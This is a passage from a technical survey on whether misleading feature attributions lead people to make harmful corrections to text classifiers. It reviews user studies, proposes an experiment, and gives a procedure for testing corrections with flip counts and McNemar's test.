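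A label can also be wrong about what a feature does to the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Turning the feature down did not steadily suppress such statements while leaving other text alone, as it should have if the label were right. Repeating the labeling without knowledge of the first label produced two different labels.

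Even a correctly labeled feature may not respond to every text its label fits. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that in a common type of autoencoder, some features, mostly rare ones, stop responding when the text is rephrased without changing its meaning. Setting such a feature to zero has no effect on texts where it was already inactive, so the model may still use the same information there.

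Autoencoders also haven't eliminated the mixed features that caused problems for FIND. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found features in Gemma-2 models that responded to "African American" but also to "incarceration". Finding them was useful because they exposed an association the model shouldn't have made, but using them to reduce bias had mixed results.

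## Whether misleading attributions cause harmful corrections

The evidence is uneven for the four steps by which a misleading attribution could make a model worse. There is good evidence that attributions can misdescribe a model, and some evidence that misleading explanations give people false beliefs. Researchers have hardly tested whether those beliefs lead to wrong corrections. In the most detailed study of whether corrections make a model worse on new data, nobody saw an attribution.

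### Explanations that misdescribe the model

In the "not good" example, two models treated "not" quite differently but had the same Shapley values. Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits with added gray squares, whose shade indicated the correct digit only in the training data. Teso and Kersting had added similar squares to clothing pictures. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' penalty on gradients, and measured how much of the square each of three explanation methods highlighted. Two of the methods, input gradients and Grad-CAM, use the network's gradients.

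| Network | Test pictures correct | Square highlighted by input gradients | By Grad-CAM | By LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Retrained | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |

The retrained network did as well as one trained on pictures without squares, so it had apparently stopped relying on the squares. A developer who looked only at input gradients would have concluded the same, but one who looked at LIME could have thought that a third of the square still mattered and kept correcting a fault that was no longer there.

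An explanation can even match all of a model's predictions and still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation uses the other, so their outputs are always the same. Suppose that on the forum, all of Marlowe's posts end with the motto "Dig for joy" and nobody else's do. A classifier that uses only the name would then match an explanation that uses only the motto on every post. If a developer deleted the motto, the classifier's predictions would stay the same, because it never used the motto.

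### What people come to believe

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations fool people. They built a model to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, the features that law students in an earlier survey had most wanted it to leave out. It ignored previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, which the students had most wanted it to use. The researchers then asked 41 of these students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Because the model was a set of if-then rules, some students could be shown the model itself. The others saw one of three explanations, also written as rules, that gave the same answer as the model in at least 97% of cases.

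| What people saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the defendant's record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the defendant's record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences were large, and people's reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Everyone had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The danger was smaller when people could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of six other students who could do this trusted the model.

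This is strong evidence that a misleading explanation can produce a false belief. But Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, used rules instead of word scores, and didn't ask for corrections. Someone who can't see race in an explanation won't ask a developer to remove it from the model, so the likely harm is that an existing fault stays, rather than that a correction makes the model worse.

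Misleading explanations usually arise by accident, and people may not pay them much attention. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared real attributions with a placebo made of random numbers. In the study, 796 crowd workers saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Each person made ten choices and saw only one kind of explanation, and all kinds were drawn as the same style of bar chart. The table shows the percentage of right choices.

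| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Ridge and lasso are two kinds of linear regression, so their weights are faithful explanations. People still chose no better with them than with random numbers, and with 27 features the ridge weights seem to have made their choices worse. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who saw random numbers ignored them and picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown. The instructions told them not to use this shortcut, but it would have been right in five of the ten cases with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, close to the 49.5% and 60.2% in the table. People who saw the ridge weights may have used it less.

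The comparison is imperfect because the ridge and lasso groups judged different models from the SHAP group. A person who picks the wrong model has probably misunderstood something, but Dinu and colleagues didn't collect corrections or retrain any models, so the study doesn't show whether such misunderstandings lead to harmful corrections.

### Whether a bad explanation leads to a bad correction

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, did collect corrections, though for images rather than text. They showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box where a classifier had supposedly found a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. When the box started in the right place, their final box covered an average of 80% of the face in one experiment and 84% in another. When it started in the wrong place, the average was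 69% in both. The order in which people saw good and bad boxes, which was the main subject of the study, made little difference.

Wrong explanations therefore led to less accurate feedback, but part of the gap arose because confirming a correct box gives a perfect answer, while moving a wrong one requires precise placement. The participants could also see where the face was, or at least guess. A developer who sees a score of −2 for "not", however, can't check it against the text, because the text doesn't show how the model used the word. The experiment also had no real classifier, so it couldn't show whether the less accurate feedback would have made one worse.

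People can also make a good correction without a correct belief about what went wrong. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a small study in which people adjusted components inside an image model to fix its mistakes. In one task, writing in the picture had caused the model's mistake. One participant identified neither the problem nor the component responsible, but fixed the prediction on the fourth attempt by changing components and watching what happened. If people can see the effect of each change, a misleading explanation may slow them down without leading to a bad final correction. But they are then relying on the cases they can see, which is also risky.

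### When practitioners edited a sentiment model

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured that risk for text. They asked people whether a classifier should use a particular word to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The screen showed the word, the classifier's performance with and without it, and ten short passages from reviews that contained it, but no attributions.

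The first experiment looked at how people decide. A hundred crowd workers each judged 56 words, and the researchers secretly invented the performance scores so that they would sometimes contradict common sense. "Amazing", for instance, had a score of 52 if the classifier used it and 94 if it didn't. The researchers took each word's polarity, meaning how positive or negative it is in general, from a dictionary called SentiWordNet. This formula fitted the answers:

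log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 ΔS + 3.464 |P| − 0.621 ΔS |P|

ΔS is the score with the word minus the score without it, and |P| is the strength of the word's polarity, both rescaled to make their effects comparable. When both are 0, the chance that a person calls the word relevant is 21%. Raising only ΔS to 1 increases the chance to 44%, while raising only |P| to 1 increases it to 90%. The chance is still 85% when |P| is 1 and ΔS is −1, meaning that a strongly emotional word appears to hurt the classifier. People took longer to judge such words, but they mostly trusted what they already believed about them.

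The second experiment used a real classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The 25 participants had studied machine learning or built models. Each person had a different set of 400 training reviews and a development set of 100, and the researchers kept 2,500 other reviews as a test set. The classifier started with about 6,460 words and short phrases, and the program prompted each person about the 56 that best predicted the labels in the training reviews. After each removal, the program retrained the classifier and updated its scores on the development set.

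| Average F-score | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The practitioners could see the first row, which looks like steady progress, but not the second. The fall of 0.011 on the test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), although Wu and colleagues sometimes write that the practitioners degraded the classifier. The paper's figures seem slightly inconsistent, because with 25 people and the reported standard deviation of 0.019, a fall of 0.011 would normally be significant. The safest conclusion is that the edits didn't help and may have done slight harm.

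The practitioners removed 28.3 of the 56 words on average, and only about half of those removals were consistent with the scores. Their decisions followed nearly the same formula as the crowd workers', with weights of 3.270 for polarity and 1.099 for the score. In a survey afterward, they rated the importance of polarity at 4.24 out of 5 and the importance of the score at 1.96.

They had some reason to distrust the scores. Including or excluding a single word changed the development score by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, a lot for one feature out of thousands. Much of that was probably chance, since the development set had only 100 reviews and a random forest comes out slightly different each time it is trained. Someone who follows such scores is partly fitting the classifier to noise. Wu and colleagues found nothing that distinguished the people whose test scores rose from those whose scores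 fell, and even the successful ones had scores that rose and fell along the way.

### The same kind of edits, simulated 97,200 times

Twenty-five people and one algorithm can't show how far the result applies, so Wu and colleagues wrote a program that edits classifiers the way a person might. They varied:

- how it decides, by following polarity alone, the development score alone, or the mixture that fitted the practitioners
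- what it changes, by deleting features, replacing words with longer phrases, or making edits until a particular misclassified text comes out right
- the texts, which were film reviews, tweets or emails that might be spam
- the number of labeled examples, which was 500, 1,000 or 5,000, with a fifth of them used as the development set
- the algorithm, which was logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest
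- the strength of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, at four levels

They ran each of the resulting 972 combinations 100 times. The program kept editing until it had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so human fatigue didn't affect the results.

| Labeled examples | Effect of the edits on the test F-score | p-value | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
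| 500 | Improved on average | below 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | No clear change | 0.359 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | Worsened on average | below 0.001 | 0.009 |

With so many runs, even a very small average effect can be statistically significant, and the standard deviations suggest that most changes were within about two points either way. The pattern is still plausible, because a classifier trained on few examples has learned little and rough edits can improve it, which fits the earlier results on feature labeling. After 5,000 examples, a classifier has already learned which words are useful, so rough edits can do more harm. The number of examples affected the final score much more than the edits did, and Wu and colleagues conclude that people's time may be better spent labeling more texts.

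None of the three ways of deciding had a significant overall effect, so following the score was no safer than following intuition. Edits slightly improved the classifier on film reviews but made it worse on tweets and spam. Edits helped under very strong regularization, but only because the regularization had made the classifier so poor that there was plenty to improve.

These experiments are good evidence that word-by-word corrections can overfit. They don't test whether misleading attributions cause the overfitting, because neither the people nor the program was given any. Wu and colleagues suggest that explanations might even help, since their participants had to guess how the classifier worked.

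### Giving a model deliberately wrong feedback

Friedrich and colleagues studied the last link without human participants, by giving models wrong corrections directly. They tested six retraining methods on the digits with gray squares and a similar set of clothing pictures. For five of the methods, correct feedback marked the square as something to ignore. For HINT, which rewards a network for using the marked region, correct feedback marked the digit or the item of clothing. Arbitrary feedback marked a small patch of background that did not include the square. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

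| Method | Correct feedback, digits | Correct feedback, clothing | Arbitrary feedback, digits | Arbitrary feedback, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients (RRR) | +19.9 | +31.1 | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM (RRR-G) | +18.5 | +20.3 | −4.2 | +7.9 |
| Penalty on influence functions (RBR) | +20.2 | +29.3 | −22.1 | −37.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition (CDEP) | +18.2 | +18.4 | +17.8 | +12.2 |
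| Reward for using marked regions (HINT) | +17.7 | −0.1 | +4.1 | −3.2 |
| CAIPI's altered copies (CE) | +20.0 | +29.4 | +0.3 | −1.2 |

Marking the background patch should make no difference, since the patch is useless, and it made little difference with CAIPI's copies and the penalty on input gradients. But the same feedback cut accuracy by 37 points with one method and raised it by 18 points with another. Friedrich and colleagues think training collapsed in the first case. In the second, most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on what the feedback marked.

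The test doesn't cover the mistake that matters most here, which is telling the network to ignore something useful. A developer would make this mistake by telling a model that handles negation correctly to ignore "not", and the result could be worse than these figures suggest.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, came closer by reversing correct feedback. Their network answered questions about pictures. Such a network can get many answers right by giving the usual answer to each type of question without really using the picture, so they tested it on questions whose usual answers differed from those in the training data. They then retrained it with HINT, giving some versions importance scores that marked the regions people consider relevant, some the same scores reversed, and some random scores. The table gives the percentage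 of correct answers.

| Regions that HINT rewarded | Usual answers differ from training | Usual answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random | 48.1 | 59.5 |

On the first kind of test, the three kinds of feedback worked about equally well, and the small differences between them were not significant. All three made the network worse on its training questions, which weakened its tendency to give the usual answer. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% with a simple penalty that used no regions at all. On the second kind of test, where that tendency helped, every version did worse than the original.

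A person could therefore give this network exactly the wrong corrections and see its score rise by eight points, or give the right ones and see it fall by three. With an update method like this, the change in score is poor evidence of how good the corrections were, and even poorer evidence of how good the explanation behind them was.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test would vary how faithful the explanations are, let people correct the model in response, retrain it and measure its performance on new data. A limited search found no published experiment that does all of this.

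Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments with hockey and baseball emails come close to testing whether misleading attributions cause harmful corrections. Highlighting words made almost no difference to the updated classifiers. But those classifiers only add up word weights, so the experiments couldn't show the effect of attributions that hide interactions between words.

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave people a harder task in *EXMOS*, though with tables of measurements instead of text. Seventy health workers had 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes from 768 patients' records. They could leave out features, exclude unusual patients or apply automatic fixes to the data, and the program retrained the model each time. One group saw summaries of the training data, such as how many values were extreme. Another saw which features mattered most according to SHAP, along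 with some if-then rules, and a third saw both kinds of explanation.

Of the 18 people who saw everything, 88.8% made the model more accurate, compared with 59% and 40% in the other two groups. (The paper reports the 59% for the group that saw data summaries, but the group sizes fit only if it belongs to the group that saw SHAP.) The people who saw everything produced significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups, whose models did not differ significantly in accuracy from each other.

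The explanation people see can affect how well they repair a model. But Bhattacharya and colleagues varied the kind and amount of information, not its faithfulness to the model, and had no group without explanations. They also asked participants to maximize the accuracy shown on the screen, which was measured on the test set. People in Wu and colleagues' study could also see the development scores as they rose, so some of these improvements may not carry over to new patients.

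### Other reasons a correction can fail

If a corrected model does worse, a misleading attribution is only one possible cause. Another is overfitting to the displayed cases, which Wu and colleagues' results show can happen without any attribution. It can also happen with a perfectly faithful attribution, if the program shows a person a pattern and then counts their approval of it as new evidence.

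People's prior beliefs may influence their corrections more than anything they are shown. In Wu and colleagues' formula, prior belief had about three times the weight of the performance score. In interviews for *EXMOS*, health workers tended to judge features by their own knowledge instead of the scores, and one dismissed insulin because nurses don't consider it important. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports a survey of 31 people who proposed ways to fix a model's error. Their proposals ranged from checking how the data had been labeled to redesigning the model, and depended heavily on what they thought had caused the error. An explanation, whether faithful or misleading, is unlikely to change a person's correction unless it changes what they think caused the error.

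A person can also understand a faithful score and still make the wrong decision. Someone who made Qu and colleagues' classifier ignore the word "problems" would be misjudging how customers write rather than misunderstanding the classifier, so a more faithful explanation wouldn't help.

Finally, the update method may be at fault, as it was when harmless feedback wrecked Friedrich and colleagues' network. Even sensible marks can be poor training material. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) proposes giving less weight to human rationales that don't let the model predict the label accurately. If a method treats all rationales as equally good, a few weak ones could make the model worse, and an experimenter might then wrongly blame the explanation.

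### An experiment that could isolate the cause

To separate these causes, researchers could give everyone the same model, the same texts and the same way of making corrections, and vary only the explanation. Four groups would be enough:

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Word scores plus separate scores for words that act together |
| Interaction-blind | One score for each word, such as Shapley values |
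| Placebo | Random scores with the same range and appearance |
| None | The text and the prediction only |

Comparing explanations with a placebo measures something different from comparing them with no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) made both comparisons in an experiment on whether explanations help people make better choices themselves. The average error was 2.52 for people who had practiced with useful explanations, 2.87 for those who had practiced with none and 3.05 for those who had practiced with placebos. Useful explanations therefore reduced error by 0.53 relative to the placebo, but by only 0.35 relative to no explanation. The three groups' satisfaction with the practice session didn't differ significantly, so asking people which explanation they liked would not have been a good substitute for measuring their error.

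The researchers would have to know how the model works to be sure which explanation was faithful. They could build full-sized versions of the two models from the "not good" example, the sound one that handles negation and the faulty one that treats "not" as negative on its own. They would then show people only texts on which the two models agree. People in the interaction-blind group couldn't tell the models apart, so the same correction would repair the faulty model and damage the sound one. The researchers would need to report the results for each model separately, since the average might show no effect.

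The researchers would need to measure each link separately. Before showing an explanation, they would record participants' prior beliefs by asking which words a good classifier should use. After showing it, they would ask what the model would predict without a particular word, to test whether the person has formed a false belief. They would then collect the correction, apply it with one fixed update method, and score the model on texts from the same source and from a different one. Participants would never see those scores, so they couldn't overfit to them.

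The update method also needs to be checked, which the researchers could do by running it with corrections they know to be right and again with random ones. If the right corrections lower the score or the random ones raise it, the method is unsuitable, and they should replace it before recruiting participants.

With a suitable method, the results for the sound model could be read like this:

| Which groups make the sound model worse | Most likely reason |
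|---|---|
| Interaction-blind only | Scores that hide interactions mislead people into harmful corrections |
| Interaction-blind and placebo | People act on whatever scores they see |
| Faithful, interaction-blind and placebo | People make bad decisions even with faithful scores, or seeing any scores encourages needless edits |
| All four | Prior beliefs, or overfitting to the texts on display |

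Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If results varied between people as much as they did among Wu and colleagues' practitioners, each group would need about 57 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 in F-score. Testing four explanations with two versions of the model would require eight groups, or about 460 people, fewer than the 713 who checked face boxes in Pesenti and colleagues' study.

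## Testing a correction before accepting it

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have no general rule for predicting whether a correction will help or harm a model, so they have to test each one. For a small classifier, this requires a spare copy of the model and some labeled texts it wasn't trained on.

### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set, and look at none of its results until the last step. Use a separate development set for everything before that.
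2. Write down what the correction should change and what it should leave alone.
3. Delete the word from a few texts, both alone and together with its neighbors, and record the outputs.
4. Compare these effects with the attribution that prompted the correction.
5. Apply the correction to a copy of the model.
6. Count the development texts that only the copy gets right (fixed) and those that only the original gets right (broken).
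7. Repeat the count on out-of-distribution data and for any group of people the correction might affect.
8. Run the copy on the test set once, then accept the correction or go back to the original.

Some interactive systems have no development set. Wu and colleagues point out that people who use these systems end up tuning the model to the test data, with no warning that it is getting worse on new texts. They suggest a "reusable holdout" for people who need to check the same held-out data many times. The method borrows from differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a dataset without revealing much about any single entry.

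### Deleting "not" from 1,000 reviews

Suppose a film-review classifier handles negation like the earlier model, giving +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for "not good". But it ignores "only", so it also gives −2 to "not only good", as in "not only good but moving". It classifies 880 of 1,000 development reviews correctly, and its 120 mistakes include 20 positive reviews that say "not only good". The Shapley values for that phrase are −2 for "not" and 0 for the other two words, so someone looking at these mistakes suggests making the classifier ignore "not".

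The developer writes down the claim behind this suggestion, which is that the model will label the 20 reviews positive and will still be right about the reviews it already labeled correctly. Then they try some deletions.

| Words deleted | Output for "not only good" | Output for "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| "not" | +2 | +2 |
| "good" | 0 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | 0 | 0 |
| "only" | −2 | n/a |

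Deleting "not" raises the output to +2, although the attribution seems to imply it would be 0. If "good" has already been deleted, deleting "not" changes nothing. The effect of "not" therefore depends on "good", which an interaction score would have shown. A correction that mentions only "not" will probably have side effects. The real fault is in the last row, where deleting "only" reverses the meaning of the phrase but leaves the output at −2. Since "only" has a score of 0, a person reading the attribution has no reason to look at that word.

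Deleting a word can leave an odd sentence, and the oddness itself may change a neural network's output. It helps to try several texts, and to replace the word as well as delete it.

Next, the developer makes a copy of the classifier that skips every "not", with all its weights unchanged.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 820 | 60 (broken) |
| **Original wrong** | 20 (fixed) | 100 |

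The 60 broken predictions are for negative reviews that say "not good". Accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. A narrower correction, which skips "not" only in the phrase "not only", fixes the same 20 predictions and breaks none, raising accuracy from 88% to 90%.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on upgrading image classifiers, calls the fixed predictions positive flips and the broken ones negative flips. Its negative flip rate, the share of all predictions that a correction breaks, is 6% for the first correction and 0% for the narrower one.

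### Why the mistakes alone are misleading

A user who sees only the 20 mistakes would approve the first correction, because deleting "not" fixes all of them. A correction does damage by making correct predictions wrong, and a list of mistakes can't show this because it leaves out the predictions that were correct.

Adding ten random reviews helps less than one might expect, because there is a 54% chance that they include none of the 60 that the correction breaks. It is better to show the user all 80 reviews whose predictions changed. Reading them also catches wrong labels, since a "fixed" prediction may now agree with a labeling error.

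### McNemar's test

The counts could differ by chance, because another 1,000 reviews would contain different phrases. The usual check is McNemar's test, which ignores the 920 reviews on which the two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If the correction made no difference to accuracy in the long run, a changed prediction would be as likely to be fixed as broken, so about 40 of the 80 should fall on each side. The test measures how far the actual counts are from an even split. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives this formula:

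χ² = (|fixed − broken| − 1)² ÷ (fixed + broken)

Subtracting 1 is a "continuity correction", which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. For 20 fixed and 60 broken, the result is 39² ÷ 80 = 19.0. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and a value as high as 19.0 about once in 77,000 times. The developer can be confident that deleting "not" makes this classifier worse on reviews like these.

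When few predictions change, the version of the test can affect the result. With 2 predictions fixed and 9 broken, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.065. The mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) favor mid-p over the exact version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The developer should pick a version before seeing the counts.

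A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a correction is harmless. If a correction fixed 35 predictions in a set of 1,000 reviews and broke 45, accuracy would fall by one point, but χ² would be only 1.0. When 8% of predictions change, a test on 1,000 reviews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 points. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference, the test would need about 6,300 reviews.

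Researchers, too, often test on too few examples to reliably detect small improvements. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) looked at MRPC, a standard test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It has 1,725 test examples, so a new model needed to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but the average improvement that papers claimed was 0.6 points. Card and colleagues add that when a small test does give a significant result, it tends to exaggerate the difference.

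Results on the development set also overstate the benefit of a correction based on mistakes in that set. The 20 fixed reviews prompted the suggestion, so the correction was expected to fix them. Deleting "not" does more harm than good even with this inflated benefit, which strengthens the case against it. The narrower correction's score of 20 to 0 is less impressive for the same reason, and the test set is needed to check whether it also works on "not only" in new reviews.

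### When the model has to be retrained

These counts apply to a classifier whose weights stay the same. If the developer retrains it without "not", the new classifier might learn to rely more on "boring" and recover some of the 60 broken reviews, or it might get some of the other 820 wrong.

Retraining a neural network changes predictions even without a correction. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, adapted BERT to four language tasks, then repeated the training with a different random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Accuracy changed by at most one point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 1,000 reviews, that would be 23 to 42 new errors, more than the 20 that the narrower correction fixes.

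McNemar's test compares two particular classifiers, so, as Dietterich warns, it doesn't allow for this variation. The developer therefore needs a control. They could retrain the model five times with the correction and five times without it, using the same five seeds, and compare the averages. For algorithms that take little compute, Dietterich recommends splitting the data in half at random five times. Each time, the developer trains on one half and tests on the other, then swaps them. This also shows how much the result depends on which texts were in the training data.

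An update can raise a model's accuracy slightly and still break many predictions that were correct. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with a larger version on a duplicate-question task, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of the predictions went from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updates to large language models break more predictions when the gain in performance is smaller. Most corrections produce small gains, so the change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many predictions they break.

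In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which answers an update would break without labeling any texts. They tested open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using clues such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best clue depended on the task and the pair of models, so a developer still needs labeled texts. Sheng and Lu also suggest sending the riskiest inputs back to the old model, which could preserve some of an update's benefits, whereas undoing the update would lose them all.

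Combining models can also reduce accidental damage. Across seven tasks, a single retrained BERT broke 4.3% of predictions on average, while a majority vote of five broke 1.9%.

### Other data and affected groups

A correction can lower accuracy on familiar data and still be right. If the forum's classifier ignored "Marlowe", it would get some answers wrong that it now gets right, for as long as Marlowe writes only about gardening. The developer should therefore decide at step 2 which data to use to judge the correction. For "Marlowe", that could be later posts, or old posts with the signatures swapped. The claim about "not" should hold for reviews of restaurants and kettles as well as films, so a fall in accuracy on those reviews would count against it.

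Totals can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose a correction to a filter for abusive posts fixes 40 predictions and breaks 30, but 25 of the 30 are harmless posts that mention one religion. Overall accuracy rises, but members of that religion have more of their posts blocked. Counting fixed and broken predictions separately for each group reveals this harm. If a group has only 50 texts in the development set, a change of two or three predictions is weak evidence either way, and the developer should collect more texts.

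### Combining corrections from several people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise relying on feedback from several people rather than one, but they list conflicting feedback as an open problem. The developer can resolve some conflicts by looking at the texts behind them. A person who has just read "not only good" may want the classifier to ignore "not", while someone who has read "not good" wants to keep it. Both are right about the text they saw, but a majority vote would ignore one of them. If each correction comes with the text that prompted it, the developer can combine the two into a narrower correction, such as ignoring "not" only in the phrase "not only".

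Other disagreements arise because people mark words differently. The disputed words that helped in Kamp and colleagues' hate speech experiments may carry partial information about the label. Kamp and colleagues add that when only one person marks each text, the quality of the marks probably depends on how freely that person marks words.

People may also disagree because they know different things. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicts how individual annotators would rate a text's offensiveness. It flags texts that the targeted group would probably rate differently from the majority. A developer reviewing corrections could likewise ask members of a group before accepting a majority's view that a word for that group is harmless.

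Wu and colleagues propose treating each correction as a noisy suggestion instead of a command. They cite Snorkel, a system that learns from many labeling rules of uneven quality by modeling how reliable each one is. Similarly, a developer could give more weight to corrections from people whose earlier ones passed the test.

Corrections need testing both separately and together. Making the model ignore only "Marlowe" or only the motto "Dig for joy" might change nothing, so a developer who tested these corrections one at a time could reject both, even though together they would fix the bug. Testing many corrections also means that some can appear to work by chance. If 20 corrections make no real difference and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 64%. Developers should therefore run the corrections that pass through the test set as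 a single batch.

### Planting a known fault

A developer can test the whole procedure, including the people in it, by planting a fault and seeing whether those people find and fix it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* calls the planted clue a decoy and sets two main conditions.

The model has to adopt the decoy, so the decoy must be simpler or more reliable than the real clues, and common enough to learn. The paper measures reliability as the largest share of one label among the texts that contain the decoy, and frequency as the share of all texts that contain it. For "Marlowe", reliability would be 99% (120 of 121 posts) and frequency 12.1% (121 of 1,000). The model must also be able to use the decoy. A classifier that only counts words, for example, can't learn a decoy based on word order.

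The decoy should also look natural, or people could spot it without an explanation. Earlier researchers inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones at random places, which made the sentences ungrammatical. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative sentence containing "movie" from a set of film review sentences, then trained BERT on the rest. On test sentences containing "movie", its accuracy was 47.5%, no better than guessing, although the decoy affected less than 3.3% of the data.

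Such a fault would barely change overall accuracy. Even if the classifier did no better than chance on 3.3% of the texts, its accuracy would fall by less than two points. *DISCO* (2024), which presents a method for finding phrases that text classifiers wrongly rely on, reports that planted phrases barely changed test scores. The developer should therefore check whether the model has adopted a decoy by testing it on texts that contain the decoy.

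The "movie" example also shows how easily a person can miss a fault. Someone who reads explanations of ten random sentences has less than a 29% chance of seeing the word, and would need to read about 90 for a 95% chance. An experiment that shows people only affected sentences will make an explanation look more useful than it is in practice.

Once the model has learned to rely on the decoy, people follow the usual procedure, and the developer measures how much of the lost accuracy their corrections restore. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with images. Planted squares reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%, and feedback on 0.4% of the training images brought it back to within 1.7 points of the original, recovering about 94% of the loss. None of the 15 text studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey used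 decoys.

It would also be sensible to include a model with no planted fault. People who expect to find a bug may "correct" a sound model, and a test that uses only faulty models would miss this.

### When to work on the data instead

If the training texts behind a mistake have the wrong labels, the developer should relabel them. Telling the model to ignore a word instead would remove a good clue to compensate for bad labels. Wrong labels in the test set matter too because, as Dietterich notes, if a fixed share of test labels are wrong at random, no classifier can have an error rate below that share.

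Missing examples are another common cause. The film-review classifier may ignore "only" because few of its training reviews contain "not only". The narrower correction handles that one phrase, but a few hundred new reviews with similar wording could also train the classifier to handle "not just good" and "not merely good".

If the remaining 100 mistakes have no word or pattern in common, labeling more reviews will probably help most. Edits are a poor substitute when labels are scarce. In a pilot simulation, Wu and colleagues edited classifiers trained on as few as five texts. The edits helped on average, but the classifiers still performed close to random guessing, with F-scores as low as 0.35.

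A developer could compare corrections with labels by training one copy of the model with an hour's worth of corrections and another with an hour's worth of labels, then counting how many development texts each copy gets right that the other gets wrong. An hour of labeling produces about 250 labels at the 14.3 seconds per document that Raghavan and colleagues measured.
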